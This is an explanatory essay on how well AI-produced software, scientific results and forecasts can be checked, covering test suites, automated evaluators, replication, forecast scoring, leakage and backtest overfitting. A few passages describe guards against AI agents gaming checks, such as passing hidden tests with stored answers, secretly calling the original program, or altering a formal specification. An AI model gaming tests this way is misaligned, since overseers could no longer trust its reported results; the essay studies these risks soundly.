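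Nineteen faults is a very good result for a program of that size, though the count includes only those that someone has found. The tests were not the only reason for it, because other copies of Claude reviewed every line and caught errors that the compiler had accepted. The 3/n bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to the 60,624 passing tests, because the agents kept revising the code until it passed. The suite had also missed many bugs in the original, and the new release fixes 128 of them. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which suggests that the new version was already running on millions of machines.

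Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* turns this kind of job into a benchmark. An agent must rebuild a program without seeing its code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and see some of the tests, and its version must produce exactly the same output. Epoch AI withholds about a third of the tests on average, which stops an agent from passing with a table of stored answers. It also scores the new version on a separate system without the original program, so the agent can't pass by secretly calling it.

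Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a person would have needed 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure because MirrorCode requires all of them. Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark was released, The Decoder reported in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*. The developers estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% (quoted in Clark, 2026). The models' training data probably included some of the original code, but the models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorized.

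Withheld tests bring MirrorCode closer to the conditions for the 3/n bound. If a program has 2,000 tests, a third are withheld, and the new version passes all of those, the bound is 3/667, or about 0.45%. The bound holds only for inputs like those in the suite, which come partly from the original developers and partly from a language model. But anyone who wants a tighter bound can run the reference program and the new version on inputs from their own use and compare the outputs.

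Exact copying is a narrow job, however. The original's bugs count as correct behaviour, and customers usually pay for software that does something their old software didn't.

### Can better tests close the gap?

Four methods make tests stronger, and AI has made all of them cheaper.

The most direct way to strengthen a test suite is to generate more tests. UTBoost did this for about $1.60 per task, which human programmers could hardly match. But a new test needs an expected result, and both UTBoost and SWE-ABS took it from a human-written fix. New work has no such fix, and a model that misunderstood the request may repeat the mistake in its tests. In one study covered by Wu and colleagues, researchers used AI-written tests to filter AI-written patches. By the benchmark's own tests, only 48% of the patches that passed the filter were correct, and the filter had rejected four-fifths of the correct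 patches.

Property-based testing doesn't require an expected result for each input. A programmer states a condition that should always hold, and a program checks it on thousands of generated inputs. For example, compressing a file and then expanding it should return the original file. This method works very well when such a condition exists, but it can miss faults that the condition doesn't cover. A "compressor" that leaves every file unchanged would pass this test. Choosing the conditions amounts to writing a small specification, which is also a step toward a proof.

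Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes or misuse of memory. Since merging the translation, Bun's developers have run its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) about 100 billion times this way, which has led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing needs no specification because a crash is nearly always a bug, but since it checks only for crashes and memory misuse, it can't detect that a program returns the wrong price. In one experiment reported by Wu and colleagues, checks for crashes and memory faults rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches. Adding those checks to a repair tool produced only one more correct repair, because the checks filter out wrong patches but don't help the tool generate correct ones.

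Mutation testing checks a test suite by planting small faults in a working program and counting how many the suite catches. It is more demanding than the common measure, coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, because a test can run a line without checking its result. In SWE-ABS, the first batch of AI-written tests exposed wrong patches in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had reached raised the number of tasks to 198, and adding tests aimed at planted faults raised it to 251.

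Stronger tests help most when a good share of the candidate patches are already right. For 95% of the passing patches to be right, the tests can let through at most about 1 in 1,900 wrong patches if 1% of the candidates are right, but about 1 in 13 if 60% are. A developer who can improve the candidates can therefore use weaker tests than one who relies on massive search, which requires tests almost as strict as a proof. In either case, it helps to withhold some tests until the end and to replace them once an agent has seen the results.

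## Which parts of empirical science can be checked cheaply?

A programmer can run a test suite on a program and rerun it a minute later. But a scientific result is usually about something outside the computer, so at least part of the check has to happen there.

Suppose researchers find, in a trial of 200 people, that a new tablet lowers blood pressure by 8 points, and conclude that doctors should prescribe it to prevent strokes. This result has a computed part, a measured part and an interpreted part.

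The computed part is everything calculated from the recorded data, such as the 8-point difference and its margin of error. Anyone with the data and code can repeat the calculation in minutes, and a formal proof could in principle certify it.

The measured part is the readings. A nurse can take a second reading and a technician can test the instrument, but no certificate can show that the readings are right, because invented readings can look exactly like real ones. A digital signature on a file of readings shows only that nobody has changed the file since someone signed it.

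The interpreted part is the step from the readings to the claim people care about. Here it includes inferring that the tablet caused the difference, that it would work in other patients, and that lower readings would mean fewer strokes. Randomly assigning patients to the tablet gives good support for the first inference. The other two need further trials, and experts may still disagree afterwards.

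### One drug candidate, from prediction to approval

Suppose a program predicts that a molecule will bind tightly to a protein that a dangerous bacterium needs. Predictions of this general kind are quick to make. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI workbench that needs only hours to find, evaluate and rank possible antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids that kill microbes). The molecule must then pass the stages in the table below. The figures are averages for anti-infective drugs from *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024), which used data from 2000 to 2018.

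| Stage | What it checks | Months until the next stage | Cost per drug (2018 dollars) | Share that go on | Left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Is it promising and safe enough to try in people? | 31 | $9.4 million | 68% | 680 |
| Phase 1 trials, about 69 people each | Do people tolerate it? | 13 | $2.8 million | 66% | 448 |
| Phase 2 trials, about 243 people each | Does it seem to work in patients? | 22 | $22.3 million | 50% | 222 |
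| Phase 3 trials, about 575 people each | Does it work in larger groups? | 22 | $41.6 million | 74% | 165 |
| Review by the Food and Drug Administration | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 15 | $2.6 million | 94% | 155 |

The whole process takes about 8.6 years, and 15.5% of candidates reach approval, compared with 8.5% for all drugs and 4.1% for cancer drugs. *Rethinking pharmaceutical development* puts the chance of approval below 1% for products still in research, presumably because it counts many candidates that companies drop before the first stage in the table.

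In drug development, the time needed jumps from hours to years when the work moves from the computer to physical experiments, and the big rise in cost comes with the later trials. Later checks are also noisier. Repeated measurements of how tightly a molecule binds usually agree closely, but some patients recover without the drug and others get worse with it. If 50% of patients recover with the drug and 40% without it, a trial needs nearly 400 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

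Each early check stands in for a later one that would take longer, and some are poor substitutes. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, covers 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries. About 20% of the studies had led to human trials. Of 83 drug treatments that reached trials and had a known outcome, only 3 had been approved as new drugs for the use tested in rodents, though 29 had approval for a different use. These figures probably understate somewhat how well rodent studies predict human results, since companies also abandon treatments for lack of money.

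### Searching with an automatic evaluator

When a computer can do the whole check, researchers can try thousands of candidates instead of choosing a few. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. A researcher supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a function that gives any candidate a score.
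2. A language model reads some of the better programs found so far and proposes a change to one of them.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores the program with its score, and the better programs become material for later proposals.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the evaluator discards its bad proposals. Everything therefore depends on the evaluator.

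AlphaEvolve found an exactly checkable way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers (matrices) with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The best general method since 1969, due to Volker Strassen, had needed 49. A program can check the new method without a separate proof by expanding the 48 products and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the definition of matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in the method to whole or half numbers, so small numerical errors could not hide a mismatch.

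In another case, AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and a simulator scored each version on records of past workloads. The winning rule also did well on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then deployed it, and measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A simulator can favour a rule that works badly in practice, but this one was accurate enough to be useful, and Google could soon measure the real outcome. Mistakes were also fairly harmless, because the rule only ranked machines that the scheduler had already found able to run the job.

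Novikov and colleagues say that the need for an automatic evaluator rules out tasks that require manual experiments, but that still leaves a good deal of science. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a similar search to write software for geospatial analysis and for predicting neural activity in zebrafish. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published in May, reports 30% fewer errors in a program that looks for DNA variants, and a model for planning electricity grids that now finds feasible solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. A feasible plan respects the grid's physical limits, which a program can check by calculation, though the plan may still be expensive.

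Quantum programs are hard to test, because ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted ones and today's quantum machines can't run the large ones. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) had language models propose circuits for an independent evaluator to verify and score. In seven of eight tasks, the circuits needed significantly fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best known ones.

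*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) replaces the evaluator with formal proof. Researchers write a specification in Lean, and teams of agents running Gemini 4 supply a program and proofs of its correctness and resource use. A separate verifier confirms that the agents haven't altered the specification, so the researchers need to review it only once, before the search begins.

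In this work, agents reduced the resources needed to compute the function arcsin, a common building block, to about 1/290 of the published baseline. Resource use here is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of operations of one demanding kind. Most of the reduction came from fast testing. The agents first searched among restricted circuits that an ordinary computer can check in seconds, which brought resource use down to about 1/260 of the baseline. Formal proof then let them use other operations and reduce it by a further 11%.

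Formal proof mattered much more for the larger problems, where testing was never possible. One was to simulate how an alpha particle loses energy in hydrogen fuel for nuclear fusion, and the new program needs 11.8 times fewer computing resources than the baseline. The Lean proof shows that the program simulates a particular model, with 218 electrons moving among 216 fixed protons, to within a stated error, but not that real fuel behaves like the model. Checking that will require a quantum computer large enough to run the program, and measurements to compare with its output.

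### Protein structures and the A-Lab

Protein structure prediction is the best example of a computation that agrees with experiment. Measuring the shape of one protein in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. As with withheld software tests, the teams cannot tune their programs to the answers. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and researchers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

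Biologists now use predicted structures for many proteins that nobody has measured. The contest's results support this practice, but less strongly for unusual proteins, because the contest only tests predictions for proteins whose structures laboratories managed to determine. Even with a correct structure, most of the work of developing a drug remains.

Materials science has had more trouble, because programs can predict huge numbers of stable crystals but someone has to make them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, where programs choose recipes, robots mix and heat the powders, and software identifies the product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. When a recipe fails, the system can try another without waiting for a person. According to Chemistry World, the team reported that the A-Lab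 ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted, or 71%.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) disputed this. The predictions assigned each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements can share positions at random. In a passage quoted by Chemistry in Australia, the critics said two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder, and that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

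Szymanski and colleagues have since reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. In their *Author Correction*, they confirm 36 of 40 successes and call the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Counting only the confirmed successes and dropping that compound from the targets lowers the success rate from 71% to 63%. They also say that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

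Both sides could argue from the available X-ray patterns without repeating the experiments. They disagreed about which crystal had produced the patterns and whether anyone had made it before. Automation had made the measured part of the work much faster, but the software was weaker at interpretation, and the reviewers at *Nature* had not caught the problem. A better program could probably fix some of this. For example, it could check whether a compound is already known partly by searching databases, provided the search allows for disorder.

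### How well does ordinary scientific checking work?

Most published research has no certificate and no automatic evaluator. Other scientists review the paper, a statistical test has to give a positive result, and readers trust the authors for the rest. Replication projects measure how well this works by collecting new evidence on published claims.

The largest recent replication programme is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its main replication results are in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which covers 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough to have an excellent chance of detecting an effect of the original size.

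| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers with a statistically significant result in the original direction | 49.3% |
| Individual claims with such a result | 55.1% |
| Papers with a significant result in the opposite direction | 9.7% |
| Range of success rates for papers across 13 definitions of success | 28.6% to 74.8% |
| Median correlation in the original studies | 0.25 |
| Median correlation in the replications | 0.10 |

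The fall in the correlations is perhaps more worrying than the success rate. A correlation of 0.25 means that one quantity accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and a correlation of 0.10 means about 1%. Many of the effects that do exist may therefore be too small to be useful.

Earlier replication projects had similar results. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that a project on 100 psychology papers matched the original results 39% of the time, and that fewer than half of 50 cancer-biology experiments were successfully replicated.

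A failed replication doesn't always mean that the original claim was wrong. The SCORE researchers ask whether a new version of a 2009 study that used President Obama as an example should use Obama again or whoever is president now. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, which is often what the scientists are trying to find out. Effects should also shrink somewhat on replication, because the project picked only positive results, and chance makes more of these overestimates than underestimates. The results vary widely across the 13 definitions, so replications themselves need interpretation.

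Fairly strict tests can still produce a success rate of one half. Suppose that scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 60 are right, and that their tests accept 80% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 48 right hypotheses and 47 wrong ones pass. A good test suite is unreliable for the same reason when most candidate patches are wrong. If AI systems propose many more hypotheses without raising the share that are right, the same statistical standard will let through many more false claims. Publishing only the successes makes this worse, since readers can't tell how many hypotheses the researchers tried.

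### Is science mostly uncheckable?

The drug pipeline and the replication projects support the view that most science is hard to check. Even with a perfect binding prediction, a drug would still need more than eight years of tests, and half of the published claims in a large part of social science don't replicate. Reviewers can check the calculations, but most of the errors that matter are probably in the measurements or the interpretation.

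However, many valuable discoveries are easy to confirm once someone has found them. Wei argues that scientific innovation differs from ordinary machine learning because solving a single problem can be enough. For example, people can use AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications without knowing whether AlphaEvolve is reliable on other problems. Measurements can also settle a claim quickly. In 2023, laboratories around the world tested LK-99, a material whose discoverers said it was a superconductor at room temperature, and rejected the claim within weeks.

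How easily an empirical claim can be checked depends on the kind of claim. It is often easy to confirm that a particular object has a particular property, because one good demonstration is enough. It is much harder to confirm that a treatment is safe or that a theory holds generally, because exceptions may be rare or take years to appear. Most fields make both kinds of claim, in different proportions.

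| Field | Often easy to confirm | Hard to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and circuit design | This method is correct and uses fewer steps | It will be useful on future machines |
| Structural biology | This protein has this shape | Changing the protein will cure a disease |
| Materials science | This sample conducts electricity without resistance | A factory can make it at a reasonable price and it will last |
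| Medicine | This molecule kills these bacteria in a dish | It is safe and effective in most patients |
| Social science | This survey gave these averages | This policy caused the change and would work elsewhere |

The optimistic view fits the first two fields best, and it also fits a fair part of materials science. The pessimistic view fits most of medicine and social science, where claims in the middle column are useful mainly as steps toward claims in the right column. Some claims in the right column are eventually settled, but often only after many years.

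No one can check the choice of a research question. Even turning a chosen goal into a score is hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They could at least see when a solution was useless and change the score. Someone who picks a research topic gets much less feedback, because they see only the results of the topic they picked. A company can find out whether its new antibiotic works, but not what its chemists would have discovered if they had spent the eight years of its development on a vaccine.

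## What can be checked when the truth arrives years later?

People can eventually observe how an inflation forecast, a share purchase or a new school policy turns out. But the outcome comes late and only once, and luck can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a foolish one turn out well. Judging a forecaster, a fund manager or a minister therefore requires averaging over many outcomes, and there are often too few.

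### Scoring a probability

The usual score for forecasts is the Brier score. It is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is q but reports p. The score she expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

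Her report affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, her expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected distance of 0.42 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%, so exaggerating improves her expected score. They propose a "Brier Index", which is 1 minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage, and they describe it as strictly proper too. A reader correctly objected that for a single question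 the Index is just 1 minus the plain distance, which is not proper, though this hardly matters over hundreds of questions.

### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose two people forecast the same questions, and one scores 0.01 better on average. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of, say, 0.15, its average over n questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n. A measured difference of 0.01 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which requires n = (1.96 × 0.15/0.01)², or about 860 questions. With that many questions, the test would still detect the better forecaster only about half the time, because luck shrinks the measured difference as often as it enlarges it. Detecting the better forecaster 80% of the time takes about 1,770 questions.

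The questions also have to be independent, and questions about the same world in the same year rarely are. If every pair of differences has a correlation of 0.01, then 860 questions provide only as much information as about 90 independent ones.

Many published comparisons are far smaller than this. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares prices on Polymarket, a betting site, with the forecasts of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101 (lower scores are better), but the comparison covered only 16 races. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead of 0.015 would have shrunk to about 0.004. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,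 so it had a reason to publicise the result.

A contest can also reward dishonest forecasts even if its scoring rule is proper. Under a proper rule, honest forecasts get the best score on average, but only the top few places win prizes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions that mostly depend on one close election. A forecaster who treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very badly half the time and very well the other half, which gives her a better chance of coming first than an honest forecaster has. The winner of one 2022 contest said he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

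### Are AI forecasters as good as skilled people?

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that asks AI systems only about events that have not happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. At that time, superforecasters were more accurate than the AI systems. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

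The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though discussion and updating are a large part of their method. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

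For about half of its questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price from a prediction market or a similar crowd forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 sets of forecasts, finds that 442 scored significantly worse than submitting that price unchanged. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. Much of the apparent forecasting skill on these questions may therefore come from the price.

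Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by hiding its professionals' forecasts from the bots and collecting new ones each season. The table shows how a team of the best bots did against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams were equally good, and a negative score means the professionals were better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Did the professionals win by a significant margin? |
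|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring score came from 99 shared questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer season. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

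The Metaculus results are the better evidence of near-parity because the human forecasts are fresh. But the results cover questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for 2040.

### Training on questions with known answers

A resolved question can be used as a training task, with the Brier score as the reward. The usual RLVR reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is a poor choice here. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that this reward encourages accuracy instead of honest probabilities and should produce overconfident models.

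Training can distort a model's forecasts even when the score is proper. Some versions of RLVR divide each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, and *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can shift the probability the model learns to report. Suppose the right forecast is 80% and a model's attempts are all close to it. Near 80%, the score used when the event doesn't happen, p², changes four times as fast as the score used when it does, (p − 1)², so the attempts' scores are four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread therefore gives non-events a quarter of their proper weight. The odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and training pulls the forecast towards 94%. Ye and colleagues leave out the division.

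They also get more training out of each event by having the model forecast it on several dates, using only the news available at the time. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On the ForecastDojo benchmark, where many questions have more than two possible answers and Brier scores run higher, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Assigning equal probabilities to every answer would have scored 0.771. However, four forecasts of one event share a single outcome, so they give much less information than forecasts of four different events would.

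The results of such training should be compared with a simple baseline. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and tested it on 265 later ones without showing it the market price. It scored 0.254 (lower is better) and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The model's lead of 0.002 over Claude is also far too small to be meaningful on 265 questions, since at a standard deviation of 0.15 the standard error is about 0.009. The training did improve calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, but calibration is a weaker achievement than accuracy. As Paleka and colleagues point out, someone who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything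 about them.

### How later information leaks in

Training and testing on past events works only if the model doesn't know what happened next. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways in which it can find out:

- The choice of questions can give away the answer. If someone in 2025 collects only resolved questions, and one asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026.
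- Search engines mishandle dates. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date became important only in 2021.
- A model may know about events after its official training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends.

Even a slight leak of the outcome can greatly inflate a forecast's score. Suppose an event happened, and a forecast made without the leak would have given it a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that full knowledge would give. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives the general rule that a forecast that moves a fraction w of the way to the truth gets 1 − (1 − w)² of the possible improvement.

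Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard test for leakage doesn't work. The test checks whether a model does better on events before its cutoff than on events after it. But what a model learned in training is more relevant to events near its cutoff than to those months later, so its scores decline with time even if nothing has leaked. When Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, comparing earlier questions with later ones, four still showed the pattern that auditors take for leakage. A better test looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff, or uses a second model with a different cutoff as a control.

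*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, raises the possibility that leakage during training also teaches models to write explanations that fit the known result instead of the evidence available at the time. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward once they resolve. Training this way is slow for long-range forecasts, because a ten-year forecast can't be rewarded until ten years have passed.

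### Why profit does not certify skill

An investor's results are usually measured by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns. A fund that beats cash by 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 16%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

After T years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √T. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, so it equals the Sharpe ratio times √T. Reaching a given t-statistic t therefore takes roughly (t / Sharpe ratio)² years. A t-statistic of 2 is about the usual threshold for significance, and 3 is a stricter one.

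| Sharpe ratio | Time needed for t = 2 | Time needed for t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 years | 144 years |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years and 3 months |
| 5 | 2 months | 4 months |

Recording returns monthly instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait. It gives twelve times as many data points, but the monthly Sharpe ratio is smaller by a factor of √12, and the two effects cancel. Making many independent bets does shorten it, because that raises the yearly ratio. A firm that makes thousands of small trades a day can learn within months whether its method works. For someone who buys a few companies and holds them for a decade, finding out may take longer than a career.

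These figures assume the fund was chosen in advance. Of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will have a t-statistic above 2 by luck, and those are the managers who advertise their results.

Even a long, smooth record can be misleading. Suppose a fund sells a kind of insurance that earns 3% in most years but has a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing 60%. Its average return is slightly negative (0.95 × 3% − 0.05 × 60% = −0.15%), yet it has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss. Over those ten years its returns wouldn't vary, so its measured Sharpe ratio would be infinite. Profit isn't a certificate of skill, because a manager can raise it by taking risks that have not yet gone wrong.

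### Backtest overfitting

Investors who don't want to wait 16 years use backtests, which apply a trading rule to past prices. A backtest takes seconds, so a computer can try thousands of rules and keep the best.

That search can make a worthless rule look profitable. Over ten years of data, the measured Sharpe ratio of a worthless rule varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√10, or 0.32. The best of 1,000 independent worthless rules will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which is a Sharpe ratio of about 1. It looks better than most real funds, although its expected future profit is zero. This is called backtest overfitting. A large search for software patches similarly turns up wrong programs that pass a test suite.

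As with software tests, an investor can guard against overfitting by withholding some years of data and trying the chosen rule on them only once. But an outsider who sees only the final backtest can't tell whether the investor did this.

AI adds the problem of leakage, because a language model trained in 2025 and asked to trade as if it were February 2020 may have learned which shares rose during the pandemic. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, recommends strict publication cutoffs for each test period and realistic trading costs, and finds that many studies report only accuracy or correlation. The historical data may also include later revisions. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures that investors saw.

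### Policies and the missing alternative

Nobody ever observes the effect of a policy directly, however long they wait. An investor can look up how other shares did, but a government that raises a tax never sees the same country in the same year without the rise.

Forecasts of the form "if we do this, that will happen" don't fill the gap. Suppose a recession is 50% likely, and the opposition has an 80% chance of winning the election if there is one and 20% if there isn't. Then the chance of a recession is 80% if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even if the election has no effect on the economy. Alexander explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that prediction markets can't settle the causal question, because they can pay out only on events that someone observes. No one can score a forecast about what a rejected policy would have done, either, so an adviser who gets a reform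 cancelled by predicting disaster with 99% confidence will never be proved wrong.

Games are an exception because players can replay them. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

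For real policies, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the policy, and the outcomes of those who miss out show roughly what would have happened without it. This gives a trustworthy estimate of the average effect on participants. It may not predict the effect of a national programme, because a job-training scheme might help 1,000 people get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have had.

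In a natural experiment, something other than the researchers creates a comparison. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage and neighbouring Pennsylvania didn't. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed fast-food restaurants in both states before and after. Average employment rose by 0.6 full-time jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.2 in Pennsylvania, so they estimated that the increase had added about 2.8 jobs per restaurant. That estimate is right only if employment in New Jersey would otherwise have changed as it did in Pennsylvania, which nobody can observe. Other economists later found from payroll records that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania.

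A surrogate measure replaces a slow outcome with a quick one that usually correlates with it, such as using test scores at age five in place of later success at school. Early scores were misleading for Tennessee's public pre-kindergarten programme. Some sites had more applicants than places and admitted children by lottery, and researchers at Vanderbilt University followed 2,990 of the applicants, all from low-income families. Among those tested early, the children who had won places were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year. By sixth grade, the lottery winners had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than the children who had lost. Evaluators who looked only at the first-year results would have judged the programme a success.

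A surrogate, such as an early test score, is reliable only if a policy's effect on it predicts the policy's effect on the final outcome. Early scores predict later ones among children in general, but that doesn't show that a policy that raises early scores will also raise later ones. The only way to confirm this is to wait for the final outcome in at least a few cases. Once officials know which surrogate counts, they can also aim at it directly, for example by teaching five-year-olds what the test covers.

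### Checks before the outcome

Some checks are available on the day someone makes a forecast. The easiest is to ask for related forecasts and see whether they are consistent. If a forecaster gives an event a 60% chance and also gives a 60% chance that it won't happen, at least one forecast must be wrong by 10 percentage points or more, whatever the truth is. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such conflicts by the profit that a trader could guarantee. Here the trader would sell both bets for 60 cents each, take in $1.20 and pay out exactly $1.

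A consistency check can therefore prove that a forecast is wrong by at least some amount, even a forecast about 2100, but it doesn't limit how large the error could be. A forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question and its opposite passes, and so does one who invents a detailed and completely false story.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that making forecasts consistent can do little to improve their accuracy. They generated related questions for each ForecastBench question and tried several ways of reconciling a model's answers. Moving the answers to the nearest consistent set improved the Brier score by only 2.8%, and having a language model make them consistent worsened it by 4.0%. They also trained a model to reconcile the answers using the reasoning behind each forecast. This removed 82–90% of the inconsistency and improved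 the score by 9.3%, but the improvement was only 2.7% without the reasoning. Most of the benefit apparently came from reconsidering the evidence, with conflicts between forecasts showing where to look.

Comparing a forecast with a market price is another early check. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. If the price is the true probability, a forecast 20 points away from it will have a Brier score that is worse by 0.2², or 0.04, on average. But if the price is wrong, the disagreement may be the most useful thing the forecaster has to offer, and scoring the forecast against the price would still penalize it.

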